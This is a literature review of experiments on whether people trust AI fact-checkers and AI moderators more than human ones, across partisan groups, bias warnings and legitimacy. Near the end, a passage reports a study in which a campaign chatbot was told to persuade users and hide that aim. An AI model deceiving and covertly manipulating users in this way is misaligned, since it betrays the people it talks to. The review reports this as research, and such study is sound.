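Guohou Shan, Sunil Wattal and Jason Thatcher found that AI fact-checks did more than human ones to make people doubt false news, but mainly among progressives, the people least likely to need persuading. The University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact-checking works, but mostly for progressives* describes their two experiments with 370 social media users in the United States and the United Kingdom. The researchers varied whether an AI, a human or nobody had checked posts about climate change, vaccines, immigration and taxes, and whether the source had a good or a poor reputation. Conservatives reacted about the same to AI and human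 fact-checks, and often gave more weight to the source's reputation.

Thatcher suggests that conservatives trust humans as predictable, reliable and familiar, while progressives perhaps trust the technology. This explanation is not fully supported by the result, since conservatives showed no clear preference for the human, and it is hard to reconcile with most Republicans' belief that fact-checkers are biased. An earlier version of the work, Shan (2024), in *Online Misinformation and Fact-Checking*, adds that the AI's advantage among progressives could be even larger when the poster had a good reputation.

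*Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI* (Zhang, Fang and Pan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 480 participants read fact-checks on health or social topics, credited to a human, an AI or the two working together. The AI label made participants think more about the typical qualities of machines, but on average they rated fact-checks credited to an AI lower in quality and viewed them more negatively. Crediting a human and an AI together raised perceived quality.

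In Chung and colleagues' experiment, partisan bias persisted under the label that combined experts with AI. Advertising human supervision may therefore be the wrong choice for platforms trying to reach people who object to human involvement, even though it pleases the average reader.

The type of news being checked also matters. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Balancing Artificial Intelligence and Human Expertise*, ran parallel experiments in South Korea and the United States. They concluded that AI is potentially more effective at checking straightforward hard news, and humans at checking soft news, which has more subjective elements. Political disputes often have both straightforward and subjective elements, since a verdict may depend partly on a published figure and partly on whether a politician used it misleadingly.

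### An AI among partisan sources

Sceptics who think fact-checkers belong to the other political side are comparing AI with a hostile source. Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) examined this comparison for news in *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* They showed 2,011 Americans five pairs of invented Facebook posts. Each post combined a source (Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or a fictitious "AI News"), an author (a named human, an AI or nobody), a political slant, an issue and a level of likes and shares. Half the participants picked the more trustworthy post in each pair, and the other half picked the one they would rather read. This design, called a conjoint experiment, varies many features at once to estimate how much each contributes to people's choices.

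Posts from an outlet on the participant's own side won 64% of the contests over trustworthiness, compared with 41% for posts from AI News and 40% for posts from the opposing side's outlet. Each would have won about half the time if the source made no difference. When people chose what to read, the figures were 58%, 45% and 42%. The pattern held for divisive issues such as abortion and for calmer ones such as infrastructure. Neither participants' trust in the media nor their general attitude to AI changed the overall pattern.

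The AI may have done poorly partly because nobody had heard of AI News. But Zoizner and colleagues also varied the author separately from the outlet, and a post was 11 percentage points more likely to win on trustworthiness with a human author than with an AI author. An unfamiliar outlet name cannot explain that difference.

This is the most discouraging result for the idea that AI is a neutral alternative, though it concerns news rather than verdicts. People may want their news from a sympathetic writer but their disputes judged impartially. A reader choosing between Fox News and AI News can pick a friendly source, while a person whose post is under review may not have that choice.

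### An early chatbot that made mistakes

In a source-label experiment, the AI's fact-check is exactly as good as the human's, because it is the same text. Real AI arbiters write their own and get some of them wrong. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, used real output from ChatGPT 3.5, a general-purpose chatbot that couldn't search the web. Their 2,159 American participants judged 40 political headlines, half of them true. The main outcome was discernment, the ability to tell true from false:

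discernment = share of true headlines believed − share of false headlines believed

Someone who believes 60% of the true headlines and 40% of the false ones scores 20 points.

ChatGPT rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it confirmed only three, called four false and was unsure about 13. Participants who had to read its fact-checks scored 4.5 points lower on discernment than people who saw no fact-checks, a difference that could be due to chance. Fact-checks written by humans raised discernment by 18 points, mainly by making people more willing to believe true headlines, which ChatGPT rarely confirmed.

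The chatbot's mistakes misled people. Belief in a true headline fell by about 13 points when the chatbot wrongly labeled it false, and belief in a false headline rose by about nine when the chatbot gave an uncertain verdict on it.

Other participants could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answer. Those who looked were 29 points more likely to believe a false headline than those who didn't, even when ChatGPT had correctly called it false. DeVerna and colleagues suspect that many had already made up their minds and looked either for confirmation or to see whether the AI was wrong. Because participants chose whether to look, the difference can't show that seeing the answer caused the belief, but it is a reason for caution about arbiters that users consult by choice.

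The comparison with human fact-checks does not test the effect of labels, because participants who saw the human fact-checks did not know who had written them. The two sets of texts also differed, and the researchers collected the human results about a year later. The 18-point gain is therefore better evidence of the quality of the fact-checks than of a preference for humans.

Results changed gradually with later models. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. It scored their agreement with PolitiFact's six ratings from 0 to 1, giving each rating equal weight. Standard models working from memory scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Built-in reasoning added little, and web search helped moderately. Given summaries of PolitiFact's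 own articles, the best model reached 0.90.

The summaries included PolitiFact's verdict, so the high score shows that a model can find and apply a human ruling, but not that it can reach one independently. The test that produced the low scores was hard, since even professional fact-checkers often disagree about degrees of truth.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports better results from live chatbots with web access. Participants could ask as many questions as they liked, and the headlines were less than six months old. Unlike ChatGPT 3.5, these chatbots improved people's ability to judge headlines, so the failure in 2023 is poor evidence that people will refuse help from current systems. But wrong verdicts still swayed beliefs, so that danger remains.

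### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement disappears once the average effect of an AI label is set beside its effect on the people who matter most here:

| Experiment | Average result for the AI label, compared with a human one | Result among sceptics, partisans or other subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | Less trusted than experts | Smaller partisan gap |
| Chae and Tewksbury | Fact-checks still improved judgment | Republicans saw less bias in some cases |
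| Hegemann | Republicans only | Slightly less engagement with misleading posts |
| Wang and Ophir | No more effective | No gain even among firm believers in machines' objectivity |
| University of Colorado Boulder | More effective at reducing belief in false news | Gain mainly among progressives |
| Zoizner and colleagues | Less trusted as an author of news | Same pattern whatever people's trust in the media |

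An AI label can lower average trust and still narrow the partisan gap, so the first and fourth rows conflict more over how partisans respond than over average trust. Hegemann also disagrees with Shan's group over whether AI has any special appeal to the right.

The results differ partly because researchers measured different things. An AI label can make a message seem less credible without making it less persuasive. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label made content seem less accurate and lowered interest in the policy it described, but had no significant effect on support for that policy. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found that messages about public policy were just as persuasive with an AI label. Their participants were 1,601 Americans who read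 about subjects such as geoengineering and drug imports, according to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages*. Experiments that measure whether a fact-check seems credible can therefore correctly reach different results from those that measure whether people still believe the claim.

Small samples are a more serious problem, especially for findings about partisan gaps. Chung and colleagues divided 645 people among four labels and two kinds of verdict, favourable or unfavourable to the participant's party. If the groups were equal, each had about 80 people. To learn whether the gap differs between two labels, a researcher has to compare four of these groups at once, and each adds its own random error. If σ is the standard deviation of people's ratings, the standard error of the comparison is roughly

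√(4 × σ² ÷ 80) ≈ 0.22σ

An experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a change in the gap only if the true change is at least about 0.6 standard deviations. That is a large effect to expect from a label, since reading the human fact-checks improved discernment by only 0.5 standard deviations in DeVerna and colleagues' first experiment. Small experiments miss many modest effects and tend to overestimate the ones they detect. Wang and Ophir's result therefore does not refute Chung and colleagues' earlier result, which should not carry much weight without a larger replication. Shan, Wattal and Thatcher had even fewer participants, split across two countries, several conditions and two political camps.

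The labels also vary, and most are vague. Gallegos and colleagues told participants that the text came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy". Zoizner and colleagues described a news outlet that worked without any human intervention. People probably react differently to an expert adviser and an unsupervised news outlet. Neither description names a company or owner, so participants have to imagine what kind of AI it is. Someone who imagines a neutral tool like a calculator will judge it more generously than someone who imagines a Californian technology firm.

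The studies also differ in which humans they compare with AI. Chung and colleagues used "human experts", and Moon and Kahlor used scientists. Hegemann's comparison with "fact-checkers" is closer to the actual dispute, because a Republican may distrust PolitiFact but not experts in general, or the reverse.

Brief exposure probably makes the results more favorable to the AI. Hegemann's participants spent a median of 11 minutes on the whole survey and had not previously seen this AI rule for or against their side. A single session cannot show whether partisans would turn against it after months of unwelcome verdicts, the way people in Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting research turned against an algorithm that made mistakes.

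Some of these experiments are also early. Shan's group used material from the 2020 and 2022 news cycles, and Chung and colleagues published in September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. Most participants in such experiments had little experience of AI chatbots and little reason to associate them with a political party. In the 2020 experiment, AI labels encouraged Republicans to share false posts, but Hegemann found the reverse five years later. This change may reflect growing familiarity with AI, although the two experiments also differed in design. If attitudes can change that much, they can change back once AI becomes a partisan issue.

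### What the experiments support about distrusters

Most of the American evidence uses party as a stand-in for distrust of fact-checkers, but not all Republicans think fact-checkers are biased. Lan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring distrust itself in *AI Agency in Fact-Checking*, though in China and without any contest between parties. They asked 506 Beijing residents 11 questions about conspiratorial orientation, a general suspicion that powerful people have hidden agendas. Participants then read an article promoting a conspiracy theory, either about Boeing and a Chinese plane crash or about Pfizer mutating the COVID-19 virus for profit. A label from an AI or a human fact-checker warned that the article might contain unverified information.

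The more suspicious people were, the more machine-like accuracy and objectivity they tended to attribute to the AI checker relative to the human one. Yet the article was no more or less credible with the AI label than with the human one, even to the most suspicious people. Lan and colleagues also asked whether people would correct friends who shared such stories. The average answers were almost identical, at 3.09 out of 5 with the AI label and 3.06 with the human one. Apart from the effect of seeing the AI as objective, less suspicious people were more willing to correct others when the check was credited to a human, but more suspicious people showed no such difference.

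So the suspicious participants had a better opinion of the machine but did not believe it more. Chae and Tewksbury's results are compatible with this, since some Republicans saw less bias when an AI was involved. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a similar partisan pattern outside fact-checking. People trusted AI search less than traditional search on average, but Republicans tended to trust it more than others did. In the same experiment, adding references to an AI's answers raised people's trust even when the references were invalid, which is a reason for caution.

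The experiments give uncertain evidence that people who distrust human fact-checkers see an AI judge as somewhat fairer, and perhaps that they treat false posts slightly better when the fact-check is credited to an AI. They don't show that these people change their minds more readily for an AI. Human fact-checkers may also be harder to improve on than they appear, since Martel and Rand found that fact-checkers' warnings work even on people who distrust them.

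These experiments also did not measure legitimacy. To measure it, researchers would have to let an AI or a human rule against something the participant had written, attach a real penalty to the ruling, and ask the participant whether the judge should have had the power to impose it.

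## Experiments that reveal whose AI it is or call it biased

Real AI arbiters usually have a known owner and a political reputation, unlike the anonymous AI in most source-label experiments. Some politicians call chatbots "woke", and people who disagree with a chatbot can look up the political donations of its maker's chief executive. To test whether these associations make people less receptive to an AI, researchers have warned participants that it favours one side, named it, and built chatbots with obvious political leanings.

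### Telling people that ChatGPT favours the other party

The most direct test is an experiment with 2,144 Americans that ran from December 17, 2025, to January 4, 2026. Each participant held at least one of six beliefs that academic economists generally reject. These included the beliefs that tax cuts pay for themselves, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, and that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. The researchers picked beliefs that would not all suit the same party.

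Participants rated how strongly they agreed with the misconception, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal). They then discussed it for three rounds with ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without inventing evidence. Afterward, participants answered the same questions again, and anyone who had switched to the economists' view scored 0.

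Before the conversation, a computer assigned each person at random to one of four groups:

- The control group saw only a waiting screen.
- A second group read that no AI is perfectly neutral, that companies work to reduce bias, and that ChatGPT's answers are better treated as helpful than as definitive.
- A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Republicans read about a liberal skew from mainstream media, academic sources and progressive websites. Democrats read about a conservative skew from cable news, X and conservative websites.
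- A fourth group read a similar warning, plus some facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had recently criticised their party. Each side also saw a photograph of him with a leading politician from the other party.

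The researchers used true statements about Altman and real photographs, so they could present the same company as either party's opponent without lying. This is a problem for a company that hopes to seem neutral by courting both parties, because critics on each side can point to what it did for the other.

In the control group, agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points. After the strongest warning it fell by 0.86 points, so the share of persuasion lost was

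(1.20 − 0.86) ÷ 1.20 ≈ 28%

The warning about training data alone produced a drop of about 22%. The difference between this and the drop from the warning that also covered Altman is small enough to be chance, so the material about him may have added little. The general warning that an AI might be biased made almost no difference, so people apparently minded hearing about bias only when they were told it was against them.

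The loss looks larger if we count only people who completely reversed their views. In the control group, 34.4% of people ended up on the economists' side, compared with 22.1% after the strongest warning, a drop of more than a third. The warnings worked on both Democrats and Republicans, so a suspicion of technology companies specific to conservatives can't explain the result.

The transcripts give some idea of what the warnings changed. To measure how argumentative people were, the researchers paired each conversation with 15 others and had a second AI model pick the one in which the human argued more. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turned these comparisons into a score for each conversation. If two conversations have scores a and b, the chance that the model picks the first is

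eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Conversations with equal scores each have an even chance, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring one about a 73% chance. As motivated reasoning would predict, people who had read that ChatGPT favoured the other party argued more and were less receptive but did not disengage.

The 28% figure could be too low or too high for everyday use. About a fifth of participants later misremembered what they had read about bias, so the warning may have had a larger effect on those who took it in. Survey participants also have a reason to finish a conversation, while an annoyed user at home can close the window. But participants read the warning immediately before talking to ChatGPT, and an accusation heard weeks earlier would probably matter less.

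### Naming Grok

People may distrust an AI that already has a political reputation even if no one calls it biased. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) reports a survey experiment in which 1,592 Americans saw fact-checks from Grok or Perplexity, an AI search company's chatbot that also answers questions on X. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies.

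When participants knew which chatbot had done the checking, however, their responses split along party lines for Grok but not for Perplexity. Rand wrote when he announced the results that trust in Grok was also "highly polarized".

The most likely explanation is reputation. Musk's politics are well known, and the people who ask Grok for fact-checks on X are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats. Perplexity has no owner as famous or as political. If this is right, people in both parties can see "an AI" as fairly neutral without seeing a particular AI that way. Perplexity's position may then be due more to its obscurity than to anything it does, and a well-publicised quarrel with either party could end it.

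A partisan reputation could also make an arbiter more persuasive to one side. A Republican who dismisses PolitiFact might accept Grok's judgment that a Republican politician is wrong, because Grok is harder to write off as pro-Democratic. But the same reputation would give Democrats a reason to reject it. Rand sees a first sign that AI is splitting along partisan lines as other media have, with "different political tribes, different AI referees".

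### Chatbots built to lean left or right

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested two live chatbots with opposite politics, and both improved people's judgment of headlines. Both used GPT-5.1, but one searched left-leaning outlets such as The Guardian and MSNBC, and the other searched right-leaning ones such as Fox News and Breitbart. The researchers also used the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before any conversation, to tell each one to reflect its side's principles. Nobody told the 705 American participants about these instructions, but they saw examples of the outlets each chatbot used, and most correctly worked out which way it leaned.

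In the first study, 412 people rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale. They checked four with one chatbot and four with the other, then rated each headline again. In the second, 293 people chose one chatbot and used it for all eight.

| Headline and verdict | Average change in trust, both chatbots assigned | Average change in trust, chatbot chosen |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, correctly called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
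| False headline, correctly called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, wrong verdict | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, wrong verdict | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Participants' trust in a headline moved toward the chatbot's verdict even when the chatbot leaned against their politics. A wrong verdict on a true headline did about as much harm as a correct one did good. Most participants could see the chatbot's political leaning but still missed too many of its mistakes.

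These results don't show how much a political lean reduces a chatbot's influence, because neither study included a neutral chatbot. The studies also had no separate group that rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, so part of the change in ratings could come from being asked again.

Perceived lean did matter in one situation. He and colleagues asked participants to place themselves and each chatbot on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative, and counted the points between the two. Someone who was slightly liberal and thought the chatbot moderate was one point away from it. They measured each person's distance from a headline in a similar way, using other people's ratings of which party it helped. For true headlines in the first study, each additional point of distance from the chatbot changed the shift in trust by about

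0.099 − 0.051 × distance from the headline

When a headline suited the person's own side, each additional point of distance from the chatbot had almost no effect on trust or raised it slightly. When the headline was four points away, each additional point of distance from the chatbot lowered trust by about 0.1 points. So when a chatbot correctly confirmed news that helped the other side, people believed the chatbot less if they thought it belonged to that side too than if it seemed closer to the middle.

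Perceived lean made no difference for false headlines. Perhaps doubting a story is easier than accepting an unwelcome one, since many people are already sceptical of online news. An AI that people associate with the other party might then still be able to persuade them to reject false stories, but have trouble persuading them to accept true ones. A single statistical interaction is weak evidence for this, and it did not reappear in the second study. Most people in that study had picked a chatbot on their own side, which left few mismatches to examine.

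### Letting users choose the judge

In the second study, 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates chose the left-leaning chatbot, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one, which relied on conservative outlets. More than a third of conservatives therefore did not choose the chatbot that matched their politics.

Letting people choose their AI arbiter can make arbiters more acceptable, because nobody has to submit to a judge they consider hostile, but it can settle disputes only while the arbiters agree. In these studies they mostly did, because they ran on the same model and both were usually right. The left-leaning chatbot labelled 88% to 91% of true headlines correctly and the right-leaning one 80% to 86%. Rival companies' chatbots could disagree much more often, and then each side would have a verdict to cite against the other.

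He and colleagues also told both chatbots to cite one or two professional fact-checking sources, such as Snopes, whenever they could. This helped the chatbots reach correct verdicts, but it meant conservatives read verdicts backed by organisations many of them distrust. The researchers suggest this partly explains why conservatives ended up trusting some true headlines less than liberals did.

The evidence for that explanation is mixed. Before they used a chatbot, conservatives already had less trust in true headlines from fact-checking sites, and the gap was about as large afterwards. In the second study, though, they also ended up less trusting of true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press, where there had been no significant gap before. Testing whether the citations were the cause would require running the same chatbot with and without them.

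An AI arbiter may depend on the human fact-checkers it appears to replace. DeVerna and colleagues' best model did well only when it had summaries of PolitiFact's articles. If an AI gets its accuracy from PolitiFact and Snopes, a person who rejects them has a good reason to reject the AI too. A company could hide the dependence by leaving out the citations, but people would then be less able to check the verdict, and finding out that the company had hidden its sources would probably do more damage than citing them.

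### An American or a Chinese fact-checker

People may also judge an AI by the country it comes from. Chua and Han (2026), in *How do users respond to AI fact-checkers?*, collected 139 responses to AI fact-checkers from either the United States or China. The fact-checker's country affected how credible people found the news it had flagged, apparently by changing how credible they found the fact-checker itself. This indirect effect depended on how involved people were in the issue, but not on how much they knew about AI.

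This evidence is weak. With about 70 people per country, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, and the more complicated findings need far larger samples. The researchers also measured the fact-checker's credibility instead of assigning it at random, so they can't be sure it caused the change in how people saw the news. The result is still a useful reminder that a nonpartisan arbiter can have a nationality, which would matter to a platform that uses one AI worldwide.

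### Why some warnings do more damage than others

Calling an AI biased does not always make it less persuasive. In *The Persuasion Machine* (2026), an episode of the podcast Scaling Laws, Rand described an experiment that his team had not yet written up, in which people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI. Democrats first read that the AI had learned from Republican politicians, Fox and Breitbart, while Republicans read that it had learned from Democratic politicians, MSNBC and CNN. These descriptions made both groups think the AI was more biased, but they changed their minds just as much.

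Rand thinks the source matters most when people can't judge the content for themselves. One man in an earlier study believed the September 11, 2001, attacks were an inside job, partly because jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel. The AI replied that steel loses half its strength at about 650°C, so it doesn't have to melt for a building to fall. The force of that argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Whether trade deficits are harmful is much harder to settle in a few sentences, so people have more reason to ask whose side the speaker is on.

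*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 Americans in which an AI argued against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. In the first, an ordinary conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When people were told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, the effect was 9.1 points, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, the effect fell to 3.8 points. Costello and colleagues also pooled three experiments and found that, even among people with fairly low trust in AI, conversations lowered belief by about 10.7 points relative to a control group.

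This is good evidence that facts account for most of the effect, but it does little to show that suspicion is harmless. The first experiment could reliably detect only losses of at least about six or seven points, and a 28% loss, as in the ChatGPT experiment, would have been about three points. The disclosure could have done as much damage as calling ChatGPT partisan, and the researchers would probably have missed it.

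Warnings have weakened an AI's influence more in conversations about political opinions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed housing policy or other political questions with an AI that argued for one side. Some participants first read that AI models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. This warning reduced how much participants changed their opinions by about 48%. It did not significantly lower their general trust in AI, and telling them which side the AI would argue for made no detectable difference.

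Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found a similar drop among 1,500 British adults. Each participant discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot working for a campaign that supported that policy. Participants saw either no disclosure, a prominent AI label, or the label along with the chatbot's aim and instructions, which included an order to hide that it was trying to persuade.

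| Subject | What people learned about the AI | Persuasion that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Economic misconceptions | No AI is perfectly neutral | About 98% |
| Economic misconceptions | Its training data favours the other party | About 78% |
| Economic misconceptions | The same, and its maker's chief executive has helped the other party | About 72% |
| Conspiracy theories | It will try to change your mind | About 83%, possibly all |
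| American political questions | It can be prompted to persuade or manipulate | About 52% |
| British policies | It is an AI | All |
| British policies | It is an AI with instructions to persuade you and hide the fact | About 50% |

The losses look largest on questions of opinion and smallest on questions with a clear factual answer. But the warnings also differed, so the table can't show whether the subject or the warning mattered more. Many political fact-checks resemble the economic questions because they combine published figures with a judgment about what the figures mean. An AI arbiter that people link to the other party might therefore lose about a quarter of its influence over them, though no experiment has tested this on actual verdicts.

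The wording of the warnings mattered. The general warning in the ChatGPT experiment had almost no effect, but it was vague and partly reassuring, since people also read that companies try to reduce bias. Orchinik and Rand's warning also named no party, but it raised the possibility of manipulation. As Tyler's theory would suggest, people seem much more tolerant of an AI that may be wrong than of one that may be working for somebody.

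These findings partly support the prediction that an AI's advantage lasts only until people link it to a side. The AI keeps most of its persuasive power after that, but its advantage over human fact-checkers was small to begin with and came largely from experiments with an anonymous AI. He and colleagues cite one in which warning labels from a generic AI worked better than labels from other sources among people with little trust in news organisations. These are the people an AI arbiter most needs to reach, but the AI in that experiment had no named maker for them to distrust.

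None of these experiments compared how the same accusation affects an AI and a human fact-checker. In the experiment with a "Blue Fact-Checker" and a "Red Fact-Checker", openly partisan humans could still correct people on the other side. An AI that loses a quarter of its influence when people call it biased might therefore become less influential than human fact-checkers, or it might remain more influential if the same accusation hurts them more.

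### Persuasion without acceptance

People may object to how an AI is being used to persuade them even when it keeps most of its influence over them. After reading about the chatbot's aim and instructions, participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study still moved 6.3 points towards the policy it promoted. But compared with people who had seen only the AI label, they argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative, considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against the campaign.

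A user might likewise accept Grok's verdict on a post and still think that Musk's company shouldn't be giving one. None of these experiments would detect that objection, because they measured what people believed about the claim or the source. In several of them, the AI was also instructed to change people's minds, and an advocate can persuade people without their granting it any right to decide.

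The British results suggest that people object to a chatbot's hidden purpose. The AI label alone changed neither their opinions nor their view of the campaign, probably because almost everyone already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Rand argues on Scaling Laws that companies should disclose who controls a model, what instructions it has and what data it learned from. Such openness hurts a campaign's chatbot, but an AI arbiter with defensible instructions might gain from publishing them, since people could check that nobody had told it to favour a side. However, its opponents would also have more text in which to look for bias.

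## Studies of human and automated decisions to remove posts

When a platform removes a post, the author loses an audience, whereas a chatbot's verdict may embarrass the author but leaves the post up. Removal makes the platform's right to decide harder to ignore, so researchers who study it have measured legitimacy more directly than those who study fact-checks. But most of their experiments date from 2020 to 2022, before chatbots could discuss a decision with the person it affected.

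### What people resent about removals

Content moderation means deciding which posts to remove, hide or label. Critics often portray it as a limit on free speech or as political targeting, as Weber, Gonçalves and colleagues note in *Who Can Say What?* A platform can also lose support by leaving a post alone. In May 2020, Twitter restricted a post by Donald Trump about the George Floyd protests, saying it glorified violence. Facebook left the post up without a label and faced a backlash, as Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021) recount in *Common sense or censorship*.

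Other complaints are about how platforms treat people whose posts they remove. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts that Facebook censored during the Palestine-Israel conflict, reviews earlier research showing that these people are commonly frustrated and that platforms don't always explain their decisions adequately. Political conservatives, transgender people and African Americans have posts and accounts moderated more often than other users. This doesn't prove unequal enforcement, because groups may differ in how often they break the rules, but people in each group can easily take it as proof. Researchers also stress that users need a way to appeal.

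More accurate enforcement would address only some of these objections. A machine that applies the same rules more consistently won't satisfy people who object to the rules themselves, or to an American company writing them for Arabic speakers.

### Who decides, and whether people agree

Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) made the most direct comparison of judges in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*. They collected 58 real posts that people might consider misinformation, hate speech or incitement to violence, and kept nine that had divided opinion in an earlier survey. They showed each of 93 American Facebook users four of the nine, each with a notice that Facebook had either removed the post or left it up, chosen at random. Each of the four notices named a different judge: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users.

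Participants rated each judge from 1 to 5 on five statements, including that it could be fair and that it "should be the authority making moderation decisions". That last statement is very close to the definition of legitimacy. Total scores could range from 5 to 25.

People rated the expert panel 1.8 points higher than the algorithm and 1.7 points higher than the jury. They rated the algorithm 0.8 points lower than the contractor, a difference that could be due to chance. Agreement with the decision mattered far more than who made it. People who agreed most with a decision rated the judge about 7.4 points higher than people who agreed least. Replacing the algorithm with experts raised ratings about as much as a one-step increase in agreement on a five-point scale.

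Disagreement with a decision reduced the algorithm's score about as much as it reduced the others'. The experiment had so few participants, though, that it could have missed a drop up to about a quarter smaller for the algorithm.

At the end, participants compared the four judges directly:

| Judge | Most impartial | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid contractor | 9% | 14% | 35% |
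| Algorithm | 51% | 30% | 34% |
| Expert panel | 28% | 41% | 9% |
| Jury of users | 18% | 28% | 27% |

Half of the participants thought the algorithm was the most impartial judge, yet a third thought it was the least trustworthy. Many doubted that it could understand context, and 16% worried that the platform could program its own biases into it. People can believe that a machine has no agenda and still prefer someone else to decide, which is a serious problem for the hope that an AI arbiter will win acceptance by seeming neutral.

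The experts' success is more encouraging for human fact-checkers than it may look, because Pan and colleagues partly had bodies such as Facebook's outside fact-checkers in mind. But participants read only a short description of "experts", and fewer than 30 participants were conservatives, so the result can't show how someone who distrusts PolitiFact would rate it against an algorithm.

In a much larger experiment, people rated human and algorithmic moderators about equally for fairness, trust and legitimacy. In April 2020, Gonçalves and colleagues showed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal a post containing either hate speech or profanity, followed by a notice that a moderator had removed it. The moderator was either a man with a local name, such as John, or an algorithm called ModerHate. The legitimacy rating included whether the moderator had the right to evaluate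 posts.

Again, people's ratings depended more on the decision than on whether a human or an automated system made it. On a seven-point scale, people rated removing hate speech 0.8 to 1.2 points fairer than removing profanity, depending on the country. Those who agreed most with the post rated the moderator's legitimacy about half a point lower than those who agreed least.

The algorithm may have benefited from clear cases, since the researchers had picked posts that were plainly hateful or plainly profane. *Shall AI moderators be made visible?* (Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues, 2022) also tested ambiguous ones. Participants spent two days on a simulated social network, where they saw moderated comments that were either unmistakably harsh or ambiguous. The network attributed the moderation to an automated system or to other users, or didn't identify who was responsible. Newswise reports that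 people trusted all of these sources about equally when the comment was plainly harassment, and questioned the AI more only when the comment was ambiguous. Disputed political posts are usually ambiguous, so an AI arbiter would mostly handle the kind of case in which people question AI more.

Participants in all three experiments were bystanders who judged decisions about other people's posts. Gonçalves and colleagues caution against applying their results to people whose own posts a moderator has removed. Those people would probably care even more about the outcome.

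### Losing to a human or an algorithmic judge

Courts also have to deal with losing parties who may not accept a decision, and legal scholars have tested whether a better procedure makes an algorithm more acceptable to them. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) uses three short stories in which a man named John Smith loses his case. He seeks a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens in the first, release on bail in the second, and a light sentence for manslaughter in the third.

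The stories varied in three ways. The judge was either a human or an algorithm, described as highly competent in both cases. John either had a hearing or didn't. At a hearing before an algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for it. The reasoning was either traceable or too complex to describe simply. Traceable reasoning followed a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor had counted and how a different fact would have changed the result.

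The first experiment had 1,710 American participants and used all three stories. The second had 5,086 and used only the bail story. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

| Change to the story | Effect on fairness, first experiment | Effect on fairness, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.30 | +0.29 |
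| Traceable instead of untraceable reasoning | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the second experiment, a hearing and traceable reasoning together raised fairness ratings by about 0.58 points, the same amount that using an algorithm lowered them. People therefore rated an algorithm with both features about as fair as a human judge with neither. They rated a human judge with both as fairer still, because these features raised the ratings of human judges at least as much.

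Which of these comparisons applies to social media depends on what the AI would replace. A platform's human reviewers are often contractors who have very little time for each post and don't hold hearings. An AI that gave the author a hearing and showed its reasoning might compare well with them. It would compare less favorably with a fact-checking outlet that contacts the person who made the claim and publishes its sources.

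Chen and colleagues also estimated how much different beliefs contributed to the gap in perceived fairness between the algorithm and human decision-makers. Doubts about the algorithm's accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and doubts about its thoroughness for 27%. The belief that it wouldn't understand John accounted for 12%, and the belief that he would feel unheard for only 2%. These figures are rough because they rest on strong assumptions about how the beliefs affect one another. If they are about right, people object more to the mistakes they expect a machine to make than to its lack of humanity, and a good enough record could change their minds.

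AI already has a record of accuracy on some legal questions. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a task from an earlier experiment with human judges, who had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a lawsuit over a car accident. GPT-5 chose the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

A similar record would probably not persuade the losers of political disputes, because those disputes rarely have a correct answer that both sides can look up.

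### What Reddit users did after real removals

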